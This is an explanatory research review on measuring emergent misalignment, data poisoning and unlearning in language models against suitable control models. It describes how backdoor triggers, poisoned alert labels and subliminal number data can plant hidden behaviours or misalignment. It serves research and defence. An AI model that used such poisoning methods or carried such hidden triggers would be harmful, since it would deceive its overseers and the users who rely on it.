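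Researchers could also tell the judge what a model was trained on and ask it to ignore habits carried over from the data. But if the judge is told which model was trained on harmful data, it may rate that model more harshly. For a fair comparison with the control, the description should mention only what the two datasets share, such as subject and format.

### Data that are harmless in one context only

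Bakman and colleagues built three datasets that were harmless in a more limited sense, since each taught behaviour that is fine in one context and wrong in another. The first recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding, the second recommended keeping and sharing research data, and the third described dangerous feats by animals or soldiers. They trained four small models on 1,000 examples from each set and tested them on questions where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as those about hiring people, users' private data or personal safety.

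Training on animal breeding raised the share of misaligned answers about gender equality from between 0.6% and 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%, depending on the model. For privacy, the share rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. The models' answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment barely changed, so a researcher who checked only those questions would have accepted all the models as benign controls.

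Whether a dataset is benign depends partly on the test. If someone used the animal-breeding model as the control for a model trained on a sexist dataset, and tested both models on gender equality, the sexist dataset might seem to have little effect.

The results for physical safety show the opposite problem, where the untouched model hides part of an effect. The questions were hard, and Llama-3-8B already did badly on them:

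| Training of Llama-3-8B | Misaligned answers on physical safety |
|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 20.9% |
| Animal breeding | 11.7% |
| Sharing research data | 10.4% |
| Dangerous feats | 27.2% |

Training on the dangerous feats raised the misalignment rate by only 6.3 percentage points compared with the untouched model. Training on either of the other two sets lowered the rate by about ten points. Compared with the models trained on those sets, the dangerous feats added 15.5 or 16.8 points, depending on the set. Bakman and colleagues emphasise the smaller increase, which correctly measures the total change but understates the effect of this particular content. Llama-3.2-3B shows the same pattern. In the two Qwen models, the other datasets hardly changed the rate, so both baselines give similar results.

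The researchers did use a trained control in one experiment. They searched Dolly, the instruction dataset from the fine-tuning attacks, for harmless questions that ask the model to pick among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. They trained some models on the 391 they found and others on 391 random Dolly examples, then asked both groups questions such as which group of job applicants to avoid. The selected examples caused more misaligned answers than the random ones. This control rules out the possibility that any training on Dolly would have had the same effect.

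### A return to the pretrained model

Some researchers doubt that the insecure-code model becomes malicious. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that fine-tuning breaks the controls OpenAI added after pretraining, so the model drifts back towards simply predicting human text, including the nasty things people sometimes write on the internet.

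To test this, the researchers repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o. They asked both the retrained model and the original to act drunk, or to tell a devout believer what they thought of God, and collected 100 answers from each. GPT-4o then estimated how likely it was that a person had written each answer, and gave much higher estimates for the insecure-code model's answers. The insecure-code model also sometimes wrote as if it were the user, beginning a sentence with "As a Muslim, I", as one would expect from a program that continues text instead of answering it.

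The experiment's only baseline is the untouched model, so it can't show that the insecure code caused the change in tone. One of the original paper's authors made this point in a reply and asked for the same test on the models trained on secure code and on insecure code requested for a class. Those models had also become less coherent than GPT-4o, without becoming misaligned. If they too sound more human, the change in tone is an effect of the training they share and can't explain why only one of the models gives malicious answers. The post concedes that the secure-code model doesn't fit its hypothesis neatly.

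Testing the hypothesis properly also requires a third baseline, the pretrained model before any chat training. Let U, C, H and P be the rates of misaligned answers for the untouched model, the control, the harmful-data model and the pretrained model. If the harmful-data model has only moved back towards its pretrained state, H should lie between U and P. Suppose that U is 0%, C is 1% and P is 8%. An H of 20% would rule out reversion as the whole explanation, because it is well above P. An H of 6% would be compatible with reversion but wouldn't prove it, since two models can have the same rate for different reasons. Researchers would have to compare the harmful-data and pretrained models on many kinds of behaviour. This test is easiest with open models, whose developers often release the pretrained version too.

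Helpful-only models provide a partial test. The 7% score of GPT-4o without safety training came from a few narrow areas, and Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only after they trained it on bad synthetic answers. If emergent misalignment were just the loss of safety training, the model should have been broadly misaligned before that. The helpful-only version of o3-mini is an even clearer case, because it scored 0% before reinforcement learning and became strongly misaligned when rewarded for wrong answers. The test is only partial because both models had still been through the rest of their chat training, and the hypothesis is about losing that as well.

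Betley and colleagues' experiment on pretrained models is better evidence against a simple reversion to behavior from before chat training. These models had no chat training to lose, but training on insecure code still made them far more misaligned than training on secure code did.

Emergent misalignment could still draw on what the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, on the pretrained GPT-4o. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and it became more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, bad training data bring out one kind of character from the pretraining data, whereas a general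 return to pretraining would bring out all kinds, most of them harmless.

### Testing every model with the same cues

All these comparisons rely on the test questions to reveal any misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues' work on conditional misalignment shows that the questions may miss it. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code for a class, with secure code as the control, the content effect was about zero on ordinary questions and about 7 points on questions that mentioned preparing class materials.

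A cue of this kind has to be given to every model in the comparison, so each cue needs its own three rates. If a team adds the classroom wording only for the harmful-data model and subtracts the untouched model's old score on plain questions, the difference also includes the effect the wording would have on a model without harmful training. That effect may be zero when the wording only mentions a class. It could be large for an instruction to answer wrongly, which Dubiński and colleagues placed before unrelated questions in their trivia experiments, because an untouched model may follow the instruction too.

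The 13 harmful datasets in EMERGE's main run all show their effects without a special cue, but several in the wider collection of 49 need one. For example, one version of the insecure-code data needs a deployment tag before every test question. Domingues and colleagues also point out that some attempts to remove emergent misalignment leave models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue. A low misalignment score on plain questions is therefore weaker evidence of alignment in a model that has had harmful training than in one that has not.

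Cues are another reason to match the prompts in a control. The classroom wording resembled the requests in the harmful dataset but not the requests for secure code, so the cue was familiar only to the models trained on the harmful data. This may be partly why the secure-code models stayed near zero. A closer control would be trained on secure code that users had requested for a class.

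## Data poisoning measured against clean training

Researchers who study emergent misalignment have to write a harmless counterpart to their harmful dataset. In data poisoning, most of that counterpart already exists because only the poisoned examples are harmful, so a copy of the model trained on the same dataset without them is a natural matched benign control.

The usual measure of a poisoning attack, the attack success rate, has no baseline. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and formally defined the common measures. Their definition of the attack success rate uses only the poisoned model and does not subtract the rate for a clean model.

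Leaving out a comparison with a cleanly trained model does little harm when such a model would never show the target behaviour, such as switching from English to German after three odd Latin words, but it can mislead when the behaviour is common. For the benchmark *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones so that a model asked for a poem would include a chosen word or kind of word. One of the words was "birds", which a 500-word poem might easily contain anyway. The researchers checked that the original models never mentioned the chosen words on unrelated tasks, but the main text doesn't report how often they did so in poems.

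They also found that attacks worked better with words that are common on the web, and suggest that such words are easier to elicit. But common words are also more likely to appear in a clean model's poems, which could explain the same result. The poisoned examples had the word in capitals, so this second explanation applies only if the automatic search ignored capitals. Testing a clean-trained model on the same poem titles would help distinguish the two explanations.

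### Removing the poison or replacing it

Researchers can make the clean dataset by deleting the poisoned examples or replacing them with clean ones. If the attacker added examples, deletion shows what would have happened without the attack, or with a perfect filter. Some researchers also want unlearning to be measured against a model retrained after deletion. If the attacker altered existing examples, researchers have to restore the clean versions to recover the original dataset.

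Deleting the poisoned examples makes the dataset smaller. If ten of 1,010 examples are poisoned, the control gets about 1% less training, which hardly matters. In pretraining the difference can be smaller still. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

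Deleting the poisoned examples can change the mix of topics much more than the size of the dataset. The 1,000 ordinary examples in *PoisonForge* come from 20 tasks, none of which is writing poems, so deleting the ten poisoned poems removes that task entirely. A comparison with the resulting control would not separate the effect of the planted word from the effect of learning to write such poems at all. Replacing the poisoned poems with ten clean ones of the same length, written by the same model, would avoid this. Repeating some of the other examples instead would restore the number of training steps but not the missing topic.

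Replacing harmful examples with clean ones also has a drawback, because the clean examples, such as correct medical answers, may make the control better behaved than a model that saw neither version.

### Alerts from a user named Alice

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025), a paper about software that sorts security alerts, reports results for the untouched, clean-trained and poisoned models. Each alert had a user's name, a line of text such as a warning about a suspicious program, and a label, benign or malicious. The clean dataset had 1,000 alerts, of which 150 were malicious. To poison it, the researchers wrote 200 malicious alerts from a user named Alice and labelled them all benign. They added half to the dataset and kept the other half for testing. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on the clean and poisoned datasets.

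| Measure | Untouched | Clean-trained | Poisoned | Total change | Training effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's malicious alerts called benign, Llama | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Alice's malicious alerts called benign, Qwen | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100 | 71 | 29 |
| Accuracy on ordinary test alerts, Llama | 18.0% | 96% | 82.7% | 64.7 | 78.0 | −13.3 |
| Accuracy on ordinary test alerts, Qwen | 17.3% | 86% | 82.7% | 65.4 | 68.7 | −3.3 |

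The poisoned models dismiss Alice's malicious alerts at a rate 100 percentage points higher than the untouched models do. The increase over clean training is 80 points for Llama but only 29 for Qwen, so most of Qwen's change would have happened without an attacker.

The poisoned model is far more accurate than the untouched model but less accurate than the clean-trained one, so its accuracy looks better or worse depending on the baseline. Karlsen and Eilertsen imagine a security team that adopts a poisoned model because it scores higher than the team's old one on a benchmark. Without a clean-trained copy, the team can't see that the accuracy should have been higher.

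The untouched models probably scored 0% on Alice's alerts because they called nearly every alert malicious, not because they could distinguish attacks from harmless activity. Their overall accuracy was only 17% to 18%, and a model that called every alert malicious would score about 15%, since 15% of the clean alerts were malicious.

The clean-trained models have the opposite weakness. Calling every alert benign would give an accuracy of about 85%, and the clean-trained Qwen scored 86%. Karlsen and Eilertsen take Qwen's 71% as a sign that it finds this user's alerts difficult, but it may have missed most malicious alerts from any user. Even Llama's 20% could be an ordinary miss rate, because an accuracy of 96% allows four errors per hundred alerts, and all four could be among the roughly 15 malicious ones.

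The poisoned models' accuracy raises a larger doubt, because their 82.7% and the untouched Qwen's 17.3% add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if the untouched Qwen called every test alert malicious and both poisoned models called every one benign. (On 110 alerts, a tenth of the poisoned dataset, these scores would be 91 and 19 correct answers.) The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the poisoned models stopped flagging any alerts as malicious rather than learning a hidden exception for Alice.

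The miss rates for other users would settle this, but the paper doesn't give them. With those rates, the part of the poison's effect that is specific to Alice would be

(Alice − others, poisoned model) − (Alice − others, clean-trained model).

If the poisoned model missed all malicious alerts from everyone, the first bracket would be zero and there would be no sign of a targeted attack, despite the 100% in the table.

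The control in this study comes from deletion, so it has fewer alerts than the poisoned dataset. Other clean datasets would change the share of malicious labels (these figures are for the whole datasets, before the researchers set aside a tenth for testing):

| Dataset | Alerts | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1,100 | 13.6% |
| Poison deleted | 1,000 | 15.0% |
| Alice's labels corrected | 1,100 | 22.7% |
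| Alice's 100 alerts replaced with correctly labelled ones, 15 of them malicious | 1,100 | 15.0% |

Correcting the labels would leave the alerts unchanged, but it would make malicious labels much more common and teach the model that Alice's alerts are always malicious. The control's miss rate for Alice might then fall almost to zero, and the content effect would approach 100 points. The last option in the table is probably the best match, since it keeps Alice's name and the dataset's size without teaching the model that Alice is either safe or dangerous.

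The study is also small. Karlsen and Eilertsen report no repeated training runs, and they generated all the alerts in one simple format. Their figures are a good example of how the baselines differ, but a weak estimate of the damage such an attack would do to a real system.

### Poisoned and unpoisoned fine-tunes

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, each on data with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger, a short string that an attacker can put in a prompt. Because all 72 models were poisoned, the baseline for each was its own text without the trigger, rather than text from a cleanly trained model.

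Comparing a poisoned model's outputs with and without the trigger works well for testing whether the trigger has an effect. The models with only 100 poisoned documents serve as a rough control for whether a strange string would confuse even a clean model. They did not break down after the trigger, while those with 250 or more did. The comparison can't detect a change that the poison causes with or without the trigger, because the change appears in both sets of outputs and subtracting one from the other removes it.

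Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of which taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 1,000 examples without poison. They tested both models on school science questions (ARC), questions about everyday physical tasks (PIQA) and harmless requests that sound harmful (XSTest).

| Test | Untouched | Without poison | Poisoned | Total change | Training effect | Content effect |
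|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% | −20 | −45 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% | −30 | −43 | 13 |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% | −7 | −18 | 11 |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% | 33 | 23 | 10 |

The poisoned model did worse than the original on tests of ability, but the copy trained without poison did even worse, so the loss comes from this kind of fine-tuning. Comparing the poisoned model only with the original would have made the poison seem responsible. Part of the loss is due to format, because the training data had no multiple-choice questions and the models then had trouble answering with a letter.

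It would be odd to conclude that the poison improved the model. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned dataset may have helped by being more varied. Their recipe pairs every poisoned example with a harmful request that the model refuses, so the poisoned dataset should contain 100 refusals as well as the 100 poisoned examples. If they used the same recipe for the copy without poison, that copy lacked both sets, and the two datasets differ in 200 examples. The extra refusals on XSTest may then come from the refusal examples rather than the poison. A tighter control would keep the refusal examples and the 100 requests with the trigger, but answer the triggered requests with refusals. The figures come from a single poisoned model and 100 questions per test, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

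Other studies of whether poisoning harms a model's general abilities use different baselines. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* compares copies of GPT-4o trained on clean and poisoned versions of the same medical tasks and describes their scores on medical exams as similar. For the vaccine advice task, the clean copy scored 81.9% on one exam and the poisoned copy 78.9%. On another exam, the scores were 73.6% and 69.9%, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

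Sun and colleagues require that a poisoned model remain about as good as one trained on clean data, but they compared their poisoned models with the original models. The scores differed by one percentage point on average. If clean fine-tuning would have raised a score by three points and the poison lowered it by three, the poisoned model would score the same as the original.

### Harm that nobody can see in the data

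Deleting poisoned examples requires knowing which ones they are, and sometimes nobody can tell by reading them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass traits to another through such data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. They then took a copy of the same model without the instruction, the "student", and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of these answers. In many cases the student began to name the teacher's favourite animal as its own.

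A preference for cats is harmless, but *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment. As with Betley and colleagues' number sequences, the control has to come from the same source. Numbers from a random-number generator would lack both the teacher's preference and every other pattern found in numbers written by a language model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) trains its control students on data from a teacher given a neutral instruction. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a preference as transferred only if the student shows it more often than both the untouched model and a control trained on data from an unbiased teacher. Instructing the teacher to have a preference produced a meaningful transfer in only one of the four models tested there.

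The wolf experiment by Nief and colleagues shows why both comparisons are useful. The untouched Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on a wolf-lover's numbers, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 50.4%, depending on LoRA's rank, which determines how many parameters LoRA can adjust. At rank 4 the rate was 9.1%, so the training seems to have had almost no effect when the result is compared with the untouched model.

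But training on numbers may itself make wolves less popular. Nief and colleagues also trained students with one system prompt and tested them with another, which mostly prevents the transfer. Students trained under a ChatGPT prompt and tested under Qwen's usual one mentioned wolves at most 1% of the time. If a control trained on neutral numbers also scored 1%, the split at rank 4 would be

0.2 = −7.9 + 8.1,

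and an untouched baseline would have hidden a content effect of about eight points. This is only a suggestion, because those students had seen the wolf-lover's numbers too, and the paper gives a single untouched rate for all the test prompts. A student trained on neutral numbers with the same prompt and rank would provide the missing figure.

The control also needs the same training method. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears when they train all the weights instead of using LoRA. For their planted words, Sun and colleagues report an average attack success of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full training, although their learning rate was ten times lower for full training. In the experiments on harmless data and refusal, full training did more damage than LoRA, so neither method is safer in general.

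Reading the data is a poor way to choose a clean replacement. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* describes traits that passed through paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it. A control dataset could therefore pass every content check and still transmit the trait. It is more reliable to find out which model wrote the data and test that model.

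The clean part of a dataset may also affect how well the poison works. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), models trained only on poisoned examples learned little or nothing of a hidden trait. When the researchers kept the poisoned examples and added more clean data, the trait appeared more often. With visible poison, however, Souly and colleagues found that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success. For hidden traits, if a filter catches only some of the poison, replacing the caught examples with clean data might therefore make the remaining poison more effective than just deleting them would.

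### Tracing the effect to single examples

A comparison between poisoned and clean training gives one figure for all the poisoned examples together. Retraining without each example in turn would separate their effects, but it is far too expensive for thousands of examples. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from a single trained model with an influence function:

influence of example m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ.

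Here φ is the behaviour of interest, such as giving misaligned answers, and ∇φ is the direction of weight change that increases it. The model's error on example m is ℓₘ, and training on that example pushes the weights in the direction −∇ℓₘ. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resist a push in each direction. An example has a large influence if its push, corrected for this resistance, points in the direction of ∇φ.

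In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) checked influence estimates by retraining. Their main dataset, 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, made the model OLMo 3 7B broadly misaligned. They ranked the examples by estimated influence, deleted a fifth of them, and retrained the model 12 times with different seeds and data orders.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
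|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | Under 5% |
| All the bad advice | About 45% |
| Without a random fifth | About 45% |
| Without the most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Without the least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The estimates clearly contain real information, because they agreed with retraining on which groups matter. They agreed even though the formula predicts the effect of counting an example slightly more in training, while retraining deletes examples completely. Li, Zhao and colleagues had found that these two changes can rank examples differently. The smaller dataset doesn't explain the result, because repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

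All the bad advice together raises misalignment by at least 40 points, but deleting a random fifth of it had almost no effect. The examples are largely redundant, and a random 5% of them was enough to reach the full misalignment rate. Deleting each random fifth in turn could therefore wrongly suggest that none of the advice matters. Deletion measures what an example adds to all the others, which can be close to zero even if the example would do a lot of damage alone.

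The baseline also determines whether the least influential examples look harmful. A model trained only on these examples became misaligned. In the full dataset, removing them increases misalignment, so they look protective there, but only because their bad advice does less damage than the rest.

Paulo and colleagues also tried a mixture of half good and half bad advice, which is closer to data poisoning. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, identified the bad advice almost perfectly, and better than the influence estimates did. Yet deleting the fifth of the examples with the highest estimated influence reduced misalignment slightly more than deleting the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful. A company that can delete only part of a suspicious dataset may therefore benefit from knowing which examples most influence its own model. Influence rankings don't transfer reliably between models,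 and for career advice the rankings for some pairs of models were negatively correlated.

None of these experiments tests the effect of an individual example. The most influential fifth contains 1,180 examples, and deleting them lowered misalignment by about five points, or roughly 0.004 points per example if they all contributed equally. Twelve training runs can't detect a difference that small, so the influence of any one example remains an estimate. Attribution is even harder for hidden traits. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that it can't do so reliably.

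## Unlearning and the model that never saw the data

Unlearning starts with the kind of model the earlier experiments produce, one already trained on data it should not have seen. The goal is to turn it into the baseline, the model that would have existed without that data.

In the invented example with rates of 2%, 12% and 40%, a method that removed only the influence of the harmful content would lower the harmful-data model's rate from 40% to the control's 12%. If it lowered the rate to the untouched model's 2%, the model would be safer, but the method would also have reversed the 10-point increase that came from ordinary training. If the rate fell only to 20%, a comparison with the harmful-data model would show a 20-point improvement but not the 8 points of damage that remained.

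Researchers usually try to make the unlearned model match the **retrained reference**, a model trained on the same data without the part to forget. This reference therefore resembles the controls that researchers make by deleting poisoned examples.

### Three models to compare with

| Comparison model | What counts as success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model before unlearning | The model does much worse on the forgotten material | A model that refuses or has broken down also does worse |
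| The model before it learned anything relevant | The model knows no more about the material than it did then | It also lacks everything useful that it learned later |
| The retrained reference | The model behaves as if it had trained without the material | Somebody has to train it |

The first comparison takes the least compute, but it encourages people to push accuracy on the forgotten data as low as possible. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* why this can be a mistake. If an image classifier has to forget every picture of a cat, a classifier retrained without those pictures will fail on cats. If it has to forget a random sample of pictures, the retrained classifier will still get most of them right, because it has learned from similar ones. If the pictures are ones the original classifier got wrong, nobody can predict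 how well the retrained classifier will do on them.

In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, the retrained model correctly answered 77–85% of the questions about the forgotten data because it could infer some of the answers from the remaining data. An unlearned model that scores 20% is therefore far from the target, although it would look better than one that scores 80% if the goal were low accuracy.

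In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had unlearned and retrained models generate text, then measured the probability each model assigned to the other's text. Methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual tests did not match the retrained model, and many left the model further from it than before unlearning.

### Four facts to forget and four to keep

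In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) ran a small experiment with all three comparison models. They taught nine open models, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, eight facts each that linked made-up subjects to made-up objects. Four facts were to be forgotten and four kept, and the training mixed them with ordinary text. With five seeds for each model, this gave 45 combinations, which they call cells.

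The models were taught facts to keep as well as facts to forget because, with only the facts to forget, restoring the copy saved before training would have unlearned those facts perfectly. With both sets, restoring that copy also erases the facts to keep.

Yang and Yeung measure the damage in nats. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, its loss is −ln p nats. A loss of zero means a probability of 1, and each additional nat divides the probability by e, or about 2.7. On the facts to keep, the model that went back to its starting point had a loss of 6.6 nats (a probability of about 0.14%), while the retrained reference had a loss of 2.4 nats (about 9%).

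To make the reference, Yang and Yeung repeated the original model's training with the same ordinary text and the same facts to keep, but without the facts to forget. They then used several unlearning methods at various strengths to produce 820 candidates, and compared them with the reference.

Researchers usually test unlearning by checking whether a candidate gives similar answers to the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung also tried new phrasings. On these, candidates that passed the usual check had a loss on the forgotten facts 2.82 nats below the level for facts the model had never seen. They made the right answers about 17 times as likely as they should have been (e^2.82 ≈ 17). The unlearning methods had mostly taught the models to avoid particular sentences.

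To find the never-learned level, Yang and Yeung used 16 more invented facts that none of the models had seen. For each fact, they calculated how far the candidate's loss had moved from that of the starting model, and then compared

(candidate − starting model, forgotten facts) with (candidate − starting model, unseen facts).

If unlearning has damaged the model in general, both losses rise, so the damage isn't mistaken for forgetting. If the first figure is clearly lower than the second, the model retains some of what it was meant to unlearn. The starting model is a poor target in this experiment, but a useful fixed reference point for measuring change.

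The test could reject candidates only if there were enough unseen facts. It ranks the 4 forgotten facts among the unseen ones, and with only 4 unseen facts there are 70 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. With 20 candidates in a cell, rejecting even one required a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so the test could not have rejected any candidate, however much the candidate had retained. With 16 unseen facts there are 4,845 arrangements, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 candidates.

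Methods that train on particular phrasings did worst, with 77–87% of their candidates rejected. Methods that edit the weights more directly removed the facts across phrasings, but they also damaged facts the model was supposed to keep.

### When the reference fails the test

Researchers often have no retrained reference, so Yang and Yeung also designed a certificate that does not need one. A candidate had to pass the test for remaining knowledge and have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it was meant to keep. It also had to pass a round-trip test, in which they taught it the forgotten facts again and checked that it returned to within 0.5 nats of the model before unlearning.

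Only 3 of the 820 candidates earned the certificate, but this doesn't show that the methods were bad, because the thresholds were too strict for models that had learned the facts this lightly. Yang and Yeung put the retrained reference through the same tests, and it earned the certificate in only 1 of the 45 cells. It usually passed the test for remaining knowledge, but it met the limit for the facts to keep in only 11 cells and the limit for the round trip in only 7. Even the model before unlearning, which had been taught all the facts to keep, met the limit for those facts in only 4 cells.

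Retraining also does not produce the same model every time. Yang and Yeung retrained the reference model three times for one model in each of five families and compared the results fact by fact. At the 90th percentile, the retrained models differed by 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the families, with a median of 0.93. A candidate that differs from one retrained model by half a nat may therefore be as close to it as another retrained model would be.

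Yang and Yeung therefore replaced the fixed thresholds with ones based on the reference's own scores and this variation. With the new thresholds, 38 candidates passed, in 15 cells. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, whose retrainings differed most, and when they applied the smallest tolerance to every family, only 4 candidates passed. Candidates pass more easily when retrainings vary more, so passing is weaker evidence for Qwen than for the other families.

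The models in this study are small, and each had only four facts to forget, so the 2.82-nat gap may not hold for large models or for data with thousands of examples. The certificate's failure is a more general warning, because nobody would have noticed it without testing the reference.

### What an unlearned model is allowed to know

Yoon and colleagues use the retrained reference to judge which capabilities an unlearned model should keep. If the unlearned model has a capability that the reference lacks, it has kept some influence of the forgotten data. Unlearning should not suppress capabilities that the reference has.

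Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Training is random, so each dataset gives a probability distribution over models. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned models have the same distribution as models trained on D without F, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ. Researchers can choose how to measure the distance, but the comparison is always with models retrained without F.

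The first half of the rule can require a model to lose a skill its developer wants to keep. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission. The model gets better at mathematics in general, and the company later has to make it unlearn the solutions. A model that refuses to repeat them would pass many current tests, but under the rule it would also have to lose whatever mathematical skill it gained from them. A method that preserves the skill may be useful, but Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning.

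Benchmarks differ in how far they apply this standard. TOFU, which uses invented facts, comes with a retrained reference model, but several later papers used its questions without that model. MUSE uses a retrained model to test for privacy leaks, but for memorised text it treats less overlap with the original as better. WMDP measures only whether a model gets worse at answering questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks.

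A developer may not want the retrained model, though. If a chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer wants it to stop, even if a model trained without the harmful documents could derive the answer from ordinary chemistry. A retrained model may also give made-up answers to questions about the missing material. Yoon and colleagues accept both concerns as legitimate but treat preventing certain answers as a different task.

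This seems right as far as measurement goes. A very low rate of bad answers does not prove that the harmful data have lost their influence, since the method may have trained the model to refuse while leaving that influence in place. Developers who claim that the data no longer affect the model therefore need the retrained reference, though those who care only about the rate do not.

### Doing without a retrained model

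For a large model, retraining can cost as much as the original training, and the developer may not have kept all the data. Yoon and colleagues reply that the goal stays the same even if checking it is expensive. They suggest substitutes, as long as researchers explain what each one leaves out. If the unwanted data was added during fine-tuning, researchers can repeat only the fine-tuning. They can also run the comparison on a smaller model, or use the last checkpoint from before the data was added.

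The checkpoint, the second of the three comparison models, is the easiest substitute to obtain. But Yang and Yeung's experiment shows that it lacks the facts the model should keep as well as those it should forget. It works better when the unwanted data came last in training and little else came with them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) want to avoid the reference altogether. In *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, they split the forgotten examples into two random halves and measure the statistical dependence between a model's outputs on the two halves. Training examples have all shaped the same weights, so the model's outputs on them should depend on each other more than its outputs on unseen examples do. They then check whether the forgotten set looks more like a set known to be in the training data or one known not to be.

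Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers retrained without part of their data, so they knew the right answer. They scored it with F1, which combines missed and false detections and equals 1 when there are none. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the score was between 0.86 and 1.00 for one type of network and between 0.45 and 0.82 for another, depending on how much data they removed and how many examples they tested. The method therefore works well in some settings but not in others, and they needed retrained models to find out which. They also chose the removed examples at random. Harmful examples differ from the rest of a training set, so a model's outputs on them may depend on each other for reasons unrelated to training.

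Yang and Yeung prove a more basic limit under some strong assumptions. Suppose that everything researchers can measure without the retrained reference model is the same in two cases, but the remaining data reveal the forgotten fact only in the first. The retrained model would have learned the fact only in the first case, so the right result of unlearning differs. A method that uses only the shared measurements must produce the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

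In TOFU, for example, the forgotten answers are partly predictable from the style of the remaining answers, so the retrained model's loss on the forgotten questions was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for new questions. Yang and Yeung's test for remaining knowledge used 8 nats as the expected loss and rejected every candidate. To estimate when a forgotten fact will still be predictable, they can at least put the relevant evidence in the starting model's prompt and check whether it can guess the fact. In a controlled test, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the retrained model and the model before unlearning.

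### Relearning tests

Two models can give the same answers and still differ internally. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) had image classifiers forget 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Several methods came close to the retrained classifier in accuracy, but every unlearned classifier's internal activations were still more similar to the original's than to the retrained classifier's. *Validity-Gated Evaluation* found the same disagreement. Of 170 unlearned models that had not broken down, 132 moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy, but 159 moved further from it in their activations.

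*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues from such results that researchers should compare the unlearned model's activations, as well as its answers, with the retrained model's. But an unlearned model starts from the original's weights and a retrained one usually starts from scratch, so some of the unlearned model's remaining similarity to the original may have nothing to do with the forgotten data. The distance between two separately retrained models would show how much difference to expect.

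Researchers can check for hidden knowledge more directly with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material and see how quickly the rest comes back. But any model can learn facts from training on them, so recovery after 50 steps, for example, doesn't by itself show whether the information was hidden or gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, saw this as the main problem with earlier tests.

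The retrained reference solves the problem if it gets the same further training. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) makes this a rule, with the same data and a matched amount of training for both models. The evidence of hidden knowledge is then

(unlearned model after − before) − (reference after − before).

Suppose both models start at 5% accuracy, and the same training takes the unlearned model to 60% and the reference model to 20%. The unlearned model gained 55 points, but the reference model gained 15 from the new training alone. The 40-point difference suggests that the unlearned model still had some knowledge to recover.

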